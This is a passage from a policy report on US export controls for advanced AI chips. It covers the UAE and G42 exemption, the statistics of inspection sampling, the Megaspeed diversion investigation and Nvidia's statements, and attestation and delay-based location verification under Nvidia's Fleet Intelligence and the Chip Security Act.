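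The rule also limits the exemption to cases where the "ultimate consignee and all end users" are on the approved list. Suppose G42 buys 1,000 servers and rents half of them to an Emirati bank that isn't on the list. If the bank is an end user, G42 needs a licence. BIS's older advice that renting out computing power doesn't count as shipping anything suggests that the bank isn't an end user, but the agency's newer view of remote access suggests that it is. A strict reading would give BIS a say over nearly every commercial tenant and make the exemption almost useless to a cloud company.

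#### The expiry and the "US company" condition

G42's permission to receive chips ends on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule's effective date, while the other permissions have no end date. BIS explains in its introduction to the rule that G42 and Core42 will have to apply for approval to continue if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. The note in the regulation omits this condition and ends the authorisation on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS", so G42 might need the agency to act even if it becomes a U.S. company.

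Neither passage defines "US company". EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control experts had never seen such language and didn't know how G42 could meet the requirement. G42 might register in an American state, sell a majority of its shares to American investors, or put only its most sensitive operations under a separate American-controlled board. Registration would be cheapest, but it could leave the same people in charge of the machines. A majority sale would change more, because the new owners could replace the management. G42 has held exploratory talks about such a sale, but in November it said only that it already had substantial ties to the United States.

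India held the plutonium and could act on its own interpretation of "peaceful" in its promise. Here, BIS decides whether G42 keeps receiving chips, so G42 bears most of the risk of a disagreement over the ambiguous wording. BIS has this advantage only over future deliveries, because the rule doesn't require G42 to return anything if it remains an Emirati company.

### Does an American operator preserve oversight?

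One argument for American operators is that, from inside the data centre, they can screen tenants, watch their activity, and refuse or suspend them. But G42 says it can watch its own tenants just as closely, so an operator's nationality affects whom it has to obey rather than what it can see. US courts can order an American company to hand over records held in Abu Dhabi. If G42 refused a request for its records, US officials would have to ask the Emirati government, whose national security adviser controls the company.

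American control also allows a quick response. Alvarez & Marsal describe an export-control directive of 12 June 2026 that required a major American AI company to stop foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models. The company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for every customer the same day. The directive later went to court. An American operator in Abu Dhabi could much more easily carry out an order to suspend one tenant.

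But an American operator has to do only what American law requires, and the July rule reduced those requirements. Microsoft and the others no longer need licences for their chips in the UAE, so BIS can't attach new security conditions to each shipment. The companies still have to follow the remote-access rule and the other end-use rules, but otherwise they decide for themselves how carefully to check a customer.

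The companies may also have reasons not to offend the host country. Microsoft owns part of G42, and EnterpriseAM expects it to use its influence in Washington to keep G42 supplied. Microsoft wouldn't necessarily hide a breach, but if it suspected one, it would have to weigh its duty to the United States against its investment, board seat and permission to do business in the UAE.

The UAE can overrule the operator on some decisions. Like any state, it can send police into a building, demand records under its own law, cut off the electricity, or refuse visas to foreign engineers. It could also forbid the export of servers, as Russia did with leased aircraft. The published terms include no promise like Luxembourg's to Estonia that its server room would be inviolable. An American operator could refuse to hand over its administrator passwords, and its head office could perhaps disable the accounts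 from abroad. But its local staff would face arrest if they disobeyed a lawful order.

The UAE may not need to compel American operators to run workloads they would refuse. Its government agencies can now receive advanced chips directly, so a ministry could buy servers and run those workloads itself. Having American companies run most of the country's data centres doesn't let Washington monitor the rest.

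An operator's control over its hardware is also limited in wartime. Just Security reports that Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March after Iranian attacks on data centres. Amazon's control of the accounts couldn't keep the machines working, and an operator that has to evacuate its staff may also lose track of the hardware.

American control would also undermine what G42 sells. It offers "sovereign AI", computing power that a customer's government controls as fully as if it owned everything itself. These customers are paying to avoid the US legal reach that makes an American operator useful to Washington. Semafor reports that G42's interest in secure systems of its own dates partly from a 2018 US law on access to data held abroad. Andrew Leber, a political scientist quoted by EnterpriseAM, summarises G42's pitch as "we are not subject to US laws" and thinks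 that becoming American would fatally compromise it.

### Did the UAE earn the exemption?

Supporters can point to costly steps that the UAE took before it got the exemption. G42 gave up its business with Chinese firms and built its data centres entirely from Western hardware. Helberg told Congress that the UAE had worked to address concerns the United States raised about transactions involving China. BIS describes the country as a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods and keeps an export control officer there. After the rule was issued, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that it would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

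The UAE also fought alongside the United States against Iran. American officials saw this as proof that it was a reliable ally, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute replied that being a great partner against Iran doesn't demonstrate an ability to keep a data centre secure. He is right, because a loyal ally can still have careless guards, or commercial interests in China that it sees no reason to give up.

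Just Security reports that only a "first batch" of the November 2025 chips had reached G42 before the July rule, so BIS had little chance to see how G42 would handle tens of thousands of Blackwell chips. G42's handling of earlier, smaller shipments is relevant, but it was under licence conditions at the time, and its next licence depended on its conduct. Good behaviour under those conditions is weaker evidence of how a company will behave without them.

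Just Security mainly objects that the United States got so little for giving up the conditions. It finds no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia, and argues that the US government can now see less and has less legal authority in the Gulf. The UAE did reaffirm its promise to invest in American data centres, and officials reportedly indicated that G42 would become mostly American-owned. But the investment doesn't help anyone check a tenant, and the ownership change hadn't happened by November.

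Critics also question whether Washington would punish a breach. In January 2025 Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. The president later reported $263 million in income from the sale. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that he hadn't discussed the UAE's chips with the Trump family or the company's executives. Even without those ties, a US government might hesitate, because the UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and already owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

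The United States still has some leverage. BIS issued the July rule without advance notice or public comment, and it could restore the licence requirement in the same way. Nvidia's chips also improve so quickly that G42 will probably still want new ones in April 2027. But until then G42 can buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell it, and the larger its stock, the longer it could manage if BIS refused to renew its permission.

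## Physical inspection and the Megaspeed case

The Gulf licences of November 2025 allowed G42 and Humain up to 35,000 advanced chips each. The simplest way to check that chips are still where they should be is to send someone to look. An inspector can count the machines, match their serial numbers against a list, and return unannounced.

Counting racks catches large losses. For example, 35,000 chips fill about 486 racks at 72 chips per rack. If the inspector finds only 470 racks, the owner has to explain where the other 16 went. A count is quick, and the inspector doesn't need to log in to anything or see what tenants are doing. But it doesn't identify the machines. A company with two data centres but only enough racks for one could truck the racks from the first to the second between visits and pass both counts.

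Checking serial numbers against a list of the shipped chips would expose that trick, because the same numbers would turn up twice. It would also expose a company that had replaced new chips with older ones. The list has to come from the manufacturer or exporter, since a recipient that wrote its own could leave off the chips it had sold. People can also forge labels, so reading the number from the chip itself is safer, though this requires opening the server or running software on it.

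An inspection shows only what is on site that day. Tom's Hardware reports that US authorities have uncovered schemes in which companies removed chips from servers after inspectors had left. If a company sends some of its machines elsewhere for six months and knows when the next visit is, it can bring them back in time. If an inspector instead has a one-in-six chance of turning up in any given month, the chance of at least one visit while the machines are away is 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67%. American officials need the host government's consent to inspect abroad, so complete surprise is hard to achieve. But a company couldn't retrieve hundreds of servers from another country with a few hours' notice, though it might with a month's.

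### How many chips to check

Reading the number of every chip in a large data centre takes a long time and may interrupt tenants' work, so an inspector can check a random sample instead. Suppose 1% of 35,000 chips are missing, which is 350 chips. Each one the inspector picks from the list has a 99% chance of being there. The chance that all of 300 picks are there is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one gap is:

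1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The formula assumes that the inspector could pick the same chip twice. In practice nobody would, which makes the true probability very slightly higher.

The sample size needed depends mainly on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. For a 95% chance of detection, it is roughly three divided by that share.

| Share of 35,000 chips missing | Number missing | Chance that a sample of 300 finds a gap | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
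|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,750 | Over 99.9% | About 60 |
| 1% | 350 | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 35 | 26% | About 3,000 |

If the inspector finds all 300 chips, probably no more than 1% are missing. But even 1% can be a lot of computing power. For example, 350 Nvidia B300s have a total TPP of 18.9 million, well above the 12 million at which the remote access rule begins to apply.

An inspector trying to save effort can also weaken the sample without noticing. Opening 38 eight-chip servers and reading every chip is easier than opening 300 servers and reading one chip in each, and it covers about the same number of chips. But a dishonest owner may have emptied whole servers and left the casings in the rack. If 1% of the servers are empty, opening 38 gives only a 32% chance of finding one. Getting back to 95% requires opening about 300.

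### When the recipient chooses what to show

The formula works only if the inspector chooses chips at random from the full list. If the data centre's manager chooses the 300 chips instead, the manager can pick them all from the 34,650 still in the building, and the inspector has no chance of discovering that others are missing. The same is true if the inspector asks to see 3,000.

A manager can get the same result by letting the inspector choose but putting part of the stock off limits, perhaps because a customer's area is confidential or a shipment hasn't been unpacked. If 5% of the chips are off limits and all 350 missing chips are supposedly among them, no sample of the other 33,250 will reveal a gap. The inspector should report the 1,750 off-limits chips as unverified and not assume they resemble the rest, because the recipient decided which ones to hide.

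A recipient may refuse for innocent reasons. A customer may have a contractual right to privacy, and opening a sealed crate may affect a warranty. A shipper can allow for this by agreeing with the recipient beforehand on what follows a refusal. For example, the inspector might put numbered seals on closed boxes and return within a month to see them opened, and the contract might treat as missing any box the recipient still won't open.

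### "Count server racks"

In 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued that checking on exported chips was easy. He was answering critics of the chip agreement with the UAE, who feared that the hardware would end up in China. In his statement, quoted in full by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Sacks called for a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach. He said that modern AI supercomputers are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, unlike diamonds in a briefcase, and that to verify their location "an auditor can just visit the data center and count server racks."

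He repeated the point at an Amazon conference that June, saying of the racks that "they don't walk out doors" (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*). In July he called stories of smuggling overblown (Combs, 2025, *'Do we have to alienate everybody?'*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made the same argument about weight.

Sacks is right that the size of server racks makes them easier to keep track of. Moving a two-ton rack takes a lorry, lifting equipment and several people, and the new owner needs a building with enough electricity and cooling to run it. If a thief emptied a large data centre, an inspector would notice on the next visit, so counting racks is a cheap and effective way to detect losses on that scale.

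But racks that arrived at the data centre by freight can also be shipped out. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm on its own block* reports two recent prosecutions over whole servers. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting $510 million worth of servers to China. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over a scheme to smuggle 74 servers there. The chips are also much smaller than the racks, and ChinaTalk objects that an owner could swap them for dummies without changing the number of racks.

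Nobody knows how much smuggling there has been. Epoch AI, a research institute, added up the public allegations of diverted or missing chips through the end of 2025. They came to the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s, or about a quarter of the computing power that China is thought to have imported legally or produced itself. Epoch warns that most of these allegations remain unproven in court and that the true figure could be higher or lower. Still, it is hard to call the problem overblown when the total could be this large.

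Sacks's argument also addresses only where the chips are. ChinaTalk considers remote use by Chinese customers far more likely than theft. Sacks did ask for a security agreement as well as a count, and a fuller agreement might cover who rents the chips. But counting racks can't show whether a recipient is complying with those terms.

### Megaspeed's purchases and the first inspections

Inspectors ran into most of these difficulties at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the Chinese gaming business 7Road spun off in 2023, according to heise online's *MSI*. The New York Times estimated that Megaspeed then bought roughly $2 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Bloomberg reviewed trade records and arrived at $4.6 billion, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip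 buyer in the Huang scandal*.

Megaspeed reportedly bought many of the chips from Aivres, the American subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The United States had put Inspur on the Entity List, but that restriction didn't extend to Aivres. Megaspeed rented much of its hardware to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, NextShark reports. Investigators therefore had to determine whether Megaspeed had sent chips to China and, separately, whether it was allowed to rent them to a Chinese company if they stayed in Malaysia.

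The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after finding suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales (Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026)). Late that year, BIS officials inspected a Megaspeed site in Malaysia and reportedly found servers that should have been running still sealed in shipping crates (Tom's Hardware). The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) places the boxes at Sedenak Tech Park, a data centre complex that was still partly under construction.

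A sealed crate might be bound for China, or it might hold a computer that will be installed on site. Huang later told senators that computers with Nvidia chips often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them. To tell these cases apart, an inspector has to record what is in the crate and return to see whether the machine is running in the same building.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out an on-site check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in what had become a criminal investigation.

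### Nvidia's visits and the unopened boxes

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had also sent its own staff to Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia, and that they had found nothing to support the claims of diversion. Some of the equipment was still in boxes. According to Huang's account in IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* quotes Huang as saying Nvidia came to think that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes".

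On this account, Nvidia acted as a careful shipper should, treating a refusal as a warning and stopping supply to the customer without waiting for proof. But Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department had asked for its records and in the same month that agents visited the company. Nvidia may therefore have acted because of the boxes, the investigation, or both. The government's public timeline doesn't give a reason.

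A physical check can also fail to account for all the chips. Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory* relays a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw in its data centres. A December 2025 account on Crypto News Navigator says Nvidia's teams had seen only a few thousand Blackwell chips there. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware hadn't gone to China, but wouldn't say whether the chips in storage made up the difference.

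That number would have settled much of the dispute. Nvidia and its partners needed only to add up the chips they had shipped, subtract those their inspectors had seen, and publish or at least report the difference. The possible gap was tens of thousands of chips, so finding it did not require a statistical sample designed to detect a 1% loss.

Nvidia's public statements seem more confident than this evidence justifies. In November 2025 the company said its visits had confirmed that the chips were "where they are supposed to be". That month Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. By mid-December Nvidia was saying it had identified "substantially" all the products and would visit again. If Huang's testimony is right, the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed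 five months before the November statements because it couldn't see inside all the boxes. Its staff may have seen the rest in the meantime, but Nvidia doesn't appear to have published a count showing this.

### When did the shipments stop?

Nvidia says it blocked sales in June 2025, and the government's timeline gives the same month. Teter said in November 2026 that the block was still in place.

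But The New York Times found shipping records showing that more than $800 million worth of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026. Most of it was listed as containing Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the Times shared some of the records with Nvidia and that the company hadn't explained why the shipments continued. Crypto News Navigator also mentions a batch of chips that arrived in November 2025, a year before the Times reported on the records.

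In a third account of how the supply ended, from heise online's summary of an earlier New York Times investigation, Nvidia was preparing further shipments when Megaspeed unexpectedly stopped paying. That would mean the customer's finances played a larger part than anything inspectors found.

Some of these accounts could be compatible. Nvidia sells much of its hardware through partners, so it may have stopped its own sales while a server maker delivered machines it had already built. The block may also have named Megaspeed but not its subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Either gap would be a serious weakness, because a buyer with several company names and sales channels could still get chips through the ones not blocked. These explanations are guesses until Nvidia accounts for the records.

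### The blacklisting

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments took the unusual step of publishing a timeline of their investigation. A week later, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, including Speedmatrix and a Singapore unit of Alibaba. BIS will normally refuse licences to sell American goods to these companies.

BIS's stated reason was a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, as quoted by Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. BIS can judge that this risk exists without proving that anyone has smuggled chips. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed with a crime. The company denies wrongdoing and says it follows US export controls, and Alibaba denies having diverted restricted chips.

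Some critics doubted that the listing would have much effect. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that BIS had left out a footnote that extends such listings to goods made abroad with American technology, including most of Nvidia's advanced chips. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, BIS replied that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is unlawful wherever they are made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely supports BIS on this, because a separate foreign direct product rule already covers such chips worldwide.

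Politicians complained more about the delay. BIS acted about two years after opening the investigation and 17 months after Nvidia's block. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, demanded an explanation, The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, accused the department of ignoring repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Investigators sometimes have good reasons to wait, since a listing can prompt a suspect to hide evidence, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since June 2025 at the latest, when agents interviewed its chief executive.

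### What Huang's testimony establishes

Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was still investigating. He also conceded that others had smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a long supply chain in which the culprit was "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

If Nvidia's staff had matched every serial number to a machine, "no proof" would be strong evidence that the chips were still in Southeast Asia. But by Huang's own account they didn't see inside every box, and they couldn't learn from the visits what had happened to chips they never saw. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, cited reports that chips supplied to Megaspeed had turned up in Shanghai. In her opening statement, reproduced in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*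 (Hendrix, 2026), she accused Huang of lying when he claimed to have counted all of Megaspeed's chips. Those reports are also allegations, but matching the serial numbers of the Shanghai chips against Nvidia's sales records could test them.

Nvidia wasn't an independent inspector either, because the customer it was checking had spent billions of dollars on its products. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* reports that Huang also had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a senior Megaspeed executive who isn't related to him, from late 2024 to early 2026. The decision to stop sales and the public assurances that followed both came during this period. He didn't tell Nvidia's board about the relationship. Jensen Huang testified that Teter made the decision and that he himself learned of it only later. If so, the relationship probably didn't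 affect that decision, but Huang himself told the public in November 2025 that there had been no diversion.

It isn't clear who was responsible for the checks. Lawmakers said Huang had described Teter as in charge of export compliance, but Teter told them he wasn't. The New York Times found that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance worldwide. Nvidia has since formed a board committee on export controls and said it will appoint a chief compliance officer and require foreign buyers to use location software.

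### The government's own inspectors

If a supplier has reasons to go easy on its customers, the government could do the inspections instead. Recent figures on how many inspectors it has are scarce. In 2022 Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, told ChinaTalk that the Commerce Department had two people in China for site visits. About 30 Chinese firms were then on BIS's list of companies it had been unable to verify, and they faced tougher restrictions if BIS couldn't check them within 60 days. Each inspector would have had about four days per firm, including travel and paperwork, and could visit only if the Chinese government agreed.

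Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, wrote in 2025 that the agency's budget had barely grown since then and had recently faced cuts. He concluded that BIS couldn't seriously inspect data centres. Staffing may have changed since, and China is an unusually difficult place to inspect. But Wolf also pointed out that no other country had its own export-control inspectors abroad, so the United States had few partners to share the work with.

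If one inspector checks a sample of 300 chips at a data centre and spends ten minutes finding, opening and recording each one, the work takes 50 hours, or more than six working days. Travel and a report would add a few more days, so each visit would take about ten working days. One inspector could therefore visit roughly two dozen large sites a year.

In their joint statement on Megaspeed, the two departments report that they have charged 17 defendants in six investigations for allegedly smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. These cases may deter other smugglers, but prosecutors can bring them only after someone has noticed that the chips are gone.

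BIS makes up for its limited staff by working with local police, as it did in Singapore, and by using information from suppliers. Huang endorsed such cooperation in his opening statement, saying that "no company alone can stop smuggling", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Cooperation with suppliers works only if they promptly report what their staff have seen. When Senator Mike Rounds asked Huang when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department that it was no longer selling to Megaspeed, Huang said he didn't know.

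## Electronic checks of location and identity

If one inspector can visit only about two dozen large data centres a year, most chips will go unchecked most of the time. Software can query every connected chip daily. Each reply can carry a digital signature that identifies the chip, and the time it takes to arrive puts an upper limit on how far away the chip is.

### How a chip proves its identity

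The signature comes from attestation. Suppose a shipper wants to check a chip that it sold to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The check has four steps:

1. During production, the manufacturer gives the chip its secret signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but making one takes the secret key.
2. The shipper sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge.
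3. The chip signs that number together with a fingerprint of its firmware, which would come out differently if a single character of the firmware changed. The result is called a signed measurement.
4. The shipper checks the signature and the number, then compares the fingerprint with reference values, which are the fingerprints of firmware that the manufacturer has approved.

The reference values matter because a genuine chip running altered firmware might give false answers to everything else the shipper asks.

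Nvidia describes its own version in the post announcing the release of Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for its data-centre chips. A program on the server collects the signed measurements and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with reference files that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. Nvidia makes the chip, writes the list of acceptable firmware and does the comparison, so a government that relies on the result has to trust Nvidia, much as it does when Nvidia's own staff inspect a customer.

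Attestation is better evidence of identity than a printed serial number. If the manufacturer's records link each key to a sale, the shipper can match the chips' replies against the list of chips it sent, and an older chip with a forged label would fail the check. But attestation doesn't show where a chip is, since the chip would give the same reply in Johor as in Shenzhen.

### How reply time limits distance

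Satellite navigation works poorly for locating a chip in a data centre. GPS signals often can't get through the walls, and people can fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Another method is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds this method much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify.

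The method uses landmarks, which are servers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If the reply arrives after 6 ms, the signal had at most 3 ms to travel each way:

6 ms ÷ 2 × 200 km per ms = 600 km

The chip is therefore no more than 600 km from the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables bend, network equipment delays signals, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the calculated distance. A checker who assumes nothing about the cable would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per ms, which raises the limit to 900 km.

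Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is but never closer, so the test gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark. A fast reply rules out distant places, but a slow one doesn't show that the chip has moved. A chip 10 km from the landmark might take 30 ms to answer over a congested network, and the checker would learn only that it is within 3,000 km. Because congestion varies, the checker can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply.

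Using several landmarks narrows the area because the chip has to be within range of all of them. Suppose two landmarks are 1,000 km apart and each gets a reply in 6 ms. The chip must be within 600 km of both, in a lens-shaped area 200 km wide and about 660 km long. The lens covers about 90,000 square kilometres, compared with about 1.13 million for a circle with a radius of 600 km, so the second landmark rules out 92% of the area the first left open. A third landmark off to one side could reduce the area further.

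How precise the check needs to be depends on how far apart the places it must distinguish are. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms to reach a landmark in Singapore. A reply within 6 ms rules out all of mainland China. But the 600 km circle around Singapore includes both Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam, so this check alone would miss a resale from one to the other, which needs a US licence. Around Hanoi, a 6 ms reply wouldn't rule out China, because the Chinese city of Nanning is only about 320 km away. To exclude Nanning, the reply would have to arrive in less than 3.2 ms.

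Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that location checks based on signal travel time are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). A signal travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so this accuracy would require a nearby landmark and a very direct connection. Even then, the check couldn't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart.

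Delay-based checks seem cheap. IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. This is well above the first figure, but a trial on H100s used servers rented from Google, which suggests that the scheme might need few new ones. Even $12.5 million is less than 0.3% of the value of the Nvidia hardware that Bloomberg traced to Megaspeed alone, which was $4.6 billion.

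### Keys, landmarks and silent chips

The distance calculation assumes that the signing key has stayed inside the chip, because only the signature ties the reply to that chip. It also assumes that the landmarks are trustworthy. A landmark with a wrong clock, or one that isn't where the checker thinks it is, puts the circle in the wrong place, so a data centre shouldn't run the landmarks that check it. These assumptions can fail, and Voltgrid News reports a warning that an attacker with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location.

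A location check also requires the chip to respond. A smuggled chip may never do so, because its new owner has no reason to connect it to the checking service. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor that imports chips legally into a country such as Malaysia and re-exports them. The shell company then disappears. The checking service would be left with a list of chips that had stopped responding or had never responded.

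Many honestly held chips don't respond either, because they are still in their boxes, broken, or in secure data centres whose owners deliberately keep them off the internet. A shipper therefore needs a rule for chips that don't respond, or an owner could avoid the check by never switching it on. The rule could, for example, allow 90 days for installation and then require the owner to connect the chip or show it to an inspector. If 34,300 of 35,000 chips responded, the inspector could concentrate on the other 700 instead of sampling the whole site.

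### What Fleet Intelligence checks

In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service, which it presented as a way for customers to keep their chips in good condition. *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* describes software that customers install to track measures such as power use, temperature and errors. The software is read-only, so it can report on a chip but can't change its settings. Nvidia also said that its chips have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

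Nvidia made the service generally available on 11 May 2026, free of charge. A program on the customer's server streams data to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Nvidia has published the program's source code, so customers can see what it collects. The service monitors Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but Nvidia offers attestation only on the two newer generations.

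Fleet Intelligence can report a Hopper chip's faults and temperatures but doesn't verify its identity by attestation. The readings come from a program on a server that the customer controls. The hardware seems capable of more, since researchers had already demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s that used the chip's ability to prove its identity. The gap matters because hundreds of thousands of Hopper chips are in use, and one of them, the H200, is the most advanced model that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

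The dashboard groups machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location into "compute zones". Nvidia's release post doesn't describe any method of verifying location, so the zone label may just be what the customer entered.

Other accounts describe the service as more capable. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country chips were in, but the company wouldn't say whether this would help against smuggling. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service judges location from server data and communication delay. If so, it may work much like the landmark method. However, neither of Nvidia's two posts mentions using delay this way, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio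 per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company hasn't specified how it will check location during audits.

The released service therefore verifies the identity and firmware of newer chips. Nvidia now says it verifies location as well, but hasn't published enough for an outsider to judge this. A timed, signed reply to an independent landmark would be strong evidence of where a chip is, while a location typed in by the customer would be little better as evidence than the customer's letter.

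### Nvidia's requirement for overseas cloud companies

On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia now called the service a secure tool for verifying the location and identity of products for US export compliance. Nvidia also said it would keep sending staff to customers' sites after delivery.

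Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 chips, a figure that no outsider has checked. The share of Nvidia's chips this represents is unclear but probably small, since Nvidia says it runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service alone. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The 100,000 are also unlikely to include many of the chips that most need checking, because the service has been voluntary until now and a company that was diverting chips would be unlikely to sign up.

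Nvidia gave no start date, list of chips covered or consequence for refusing to install the software, Voltgrid News reports. It also stated no penalty for failing to respond. Voltgrid News treats installation as a condition of buying, and Nvidia could stop selling to a neocloud that refuses, but it hasn't promised to do so. Outsiders have reason to want the details because Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary apparently kept receiving Nvidia hardware for months after Nvidia said it had blocked sales.

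Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia servers and has an office in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if doing so helped its customers get approval for chips. He also worried that the new US rules were adding work for honest customers who had already passed background checks. His answer suggests that electronic checks could spread even if the law doesn't require them, because buyers will probably accept monitoring if it makes their next licence easier to get.

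The requirement may still miss the shell companies that Grunewald describes, because it applies to neoclouds, which rent out computing power, and not to distributors that resell sealed servers. To catch such a distributor, Nvidia would have to compare the chips that report to Fleet Intelligence with all the chips that it and its partners have sold, and follow up on any that are missing. Nvidia hasn't said that it will do this, or whether BIS will receive the data outside formal audits. If BIS sees the records only when it asks for them, it has to suspect a customer first.

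### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress may soon require this kind of checking by law. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that the original bill would require chipmakers to include location-verification technology in chips before exporting them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version 42 to 0 in March 2026, shortly after prosecutors charged people linked to Super Micro with diverting servers to China.

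Press reports disagree about what the bill now requires. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters article from December 2026, says chipmakers would have to track the location of their chips. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported after the committee vote that the bill doesn't require companies to install location tracking.

The latest published text supports ZDNet Korea. Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's lead sponsor in the House, offered it as an addition to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), dated 28 June. It would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted them. It defines such mechanisms broadly and gives these examples, joined by "or":

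- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be;
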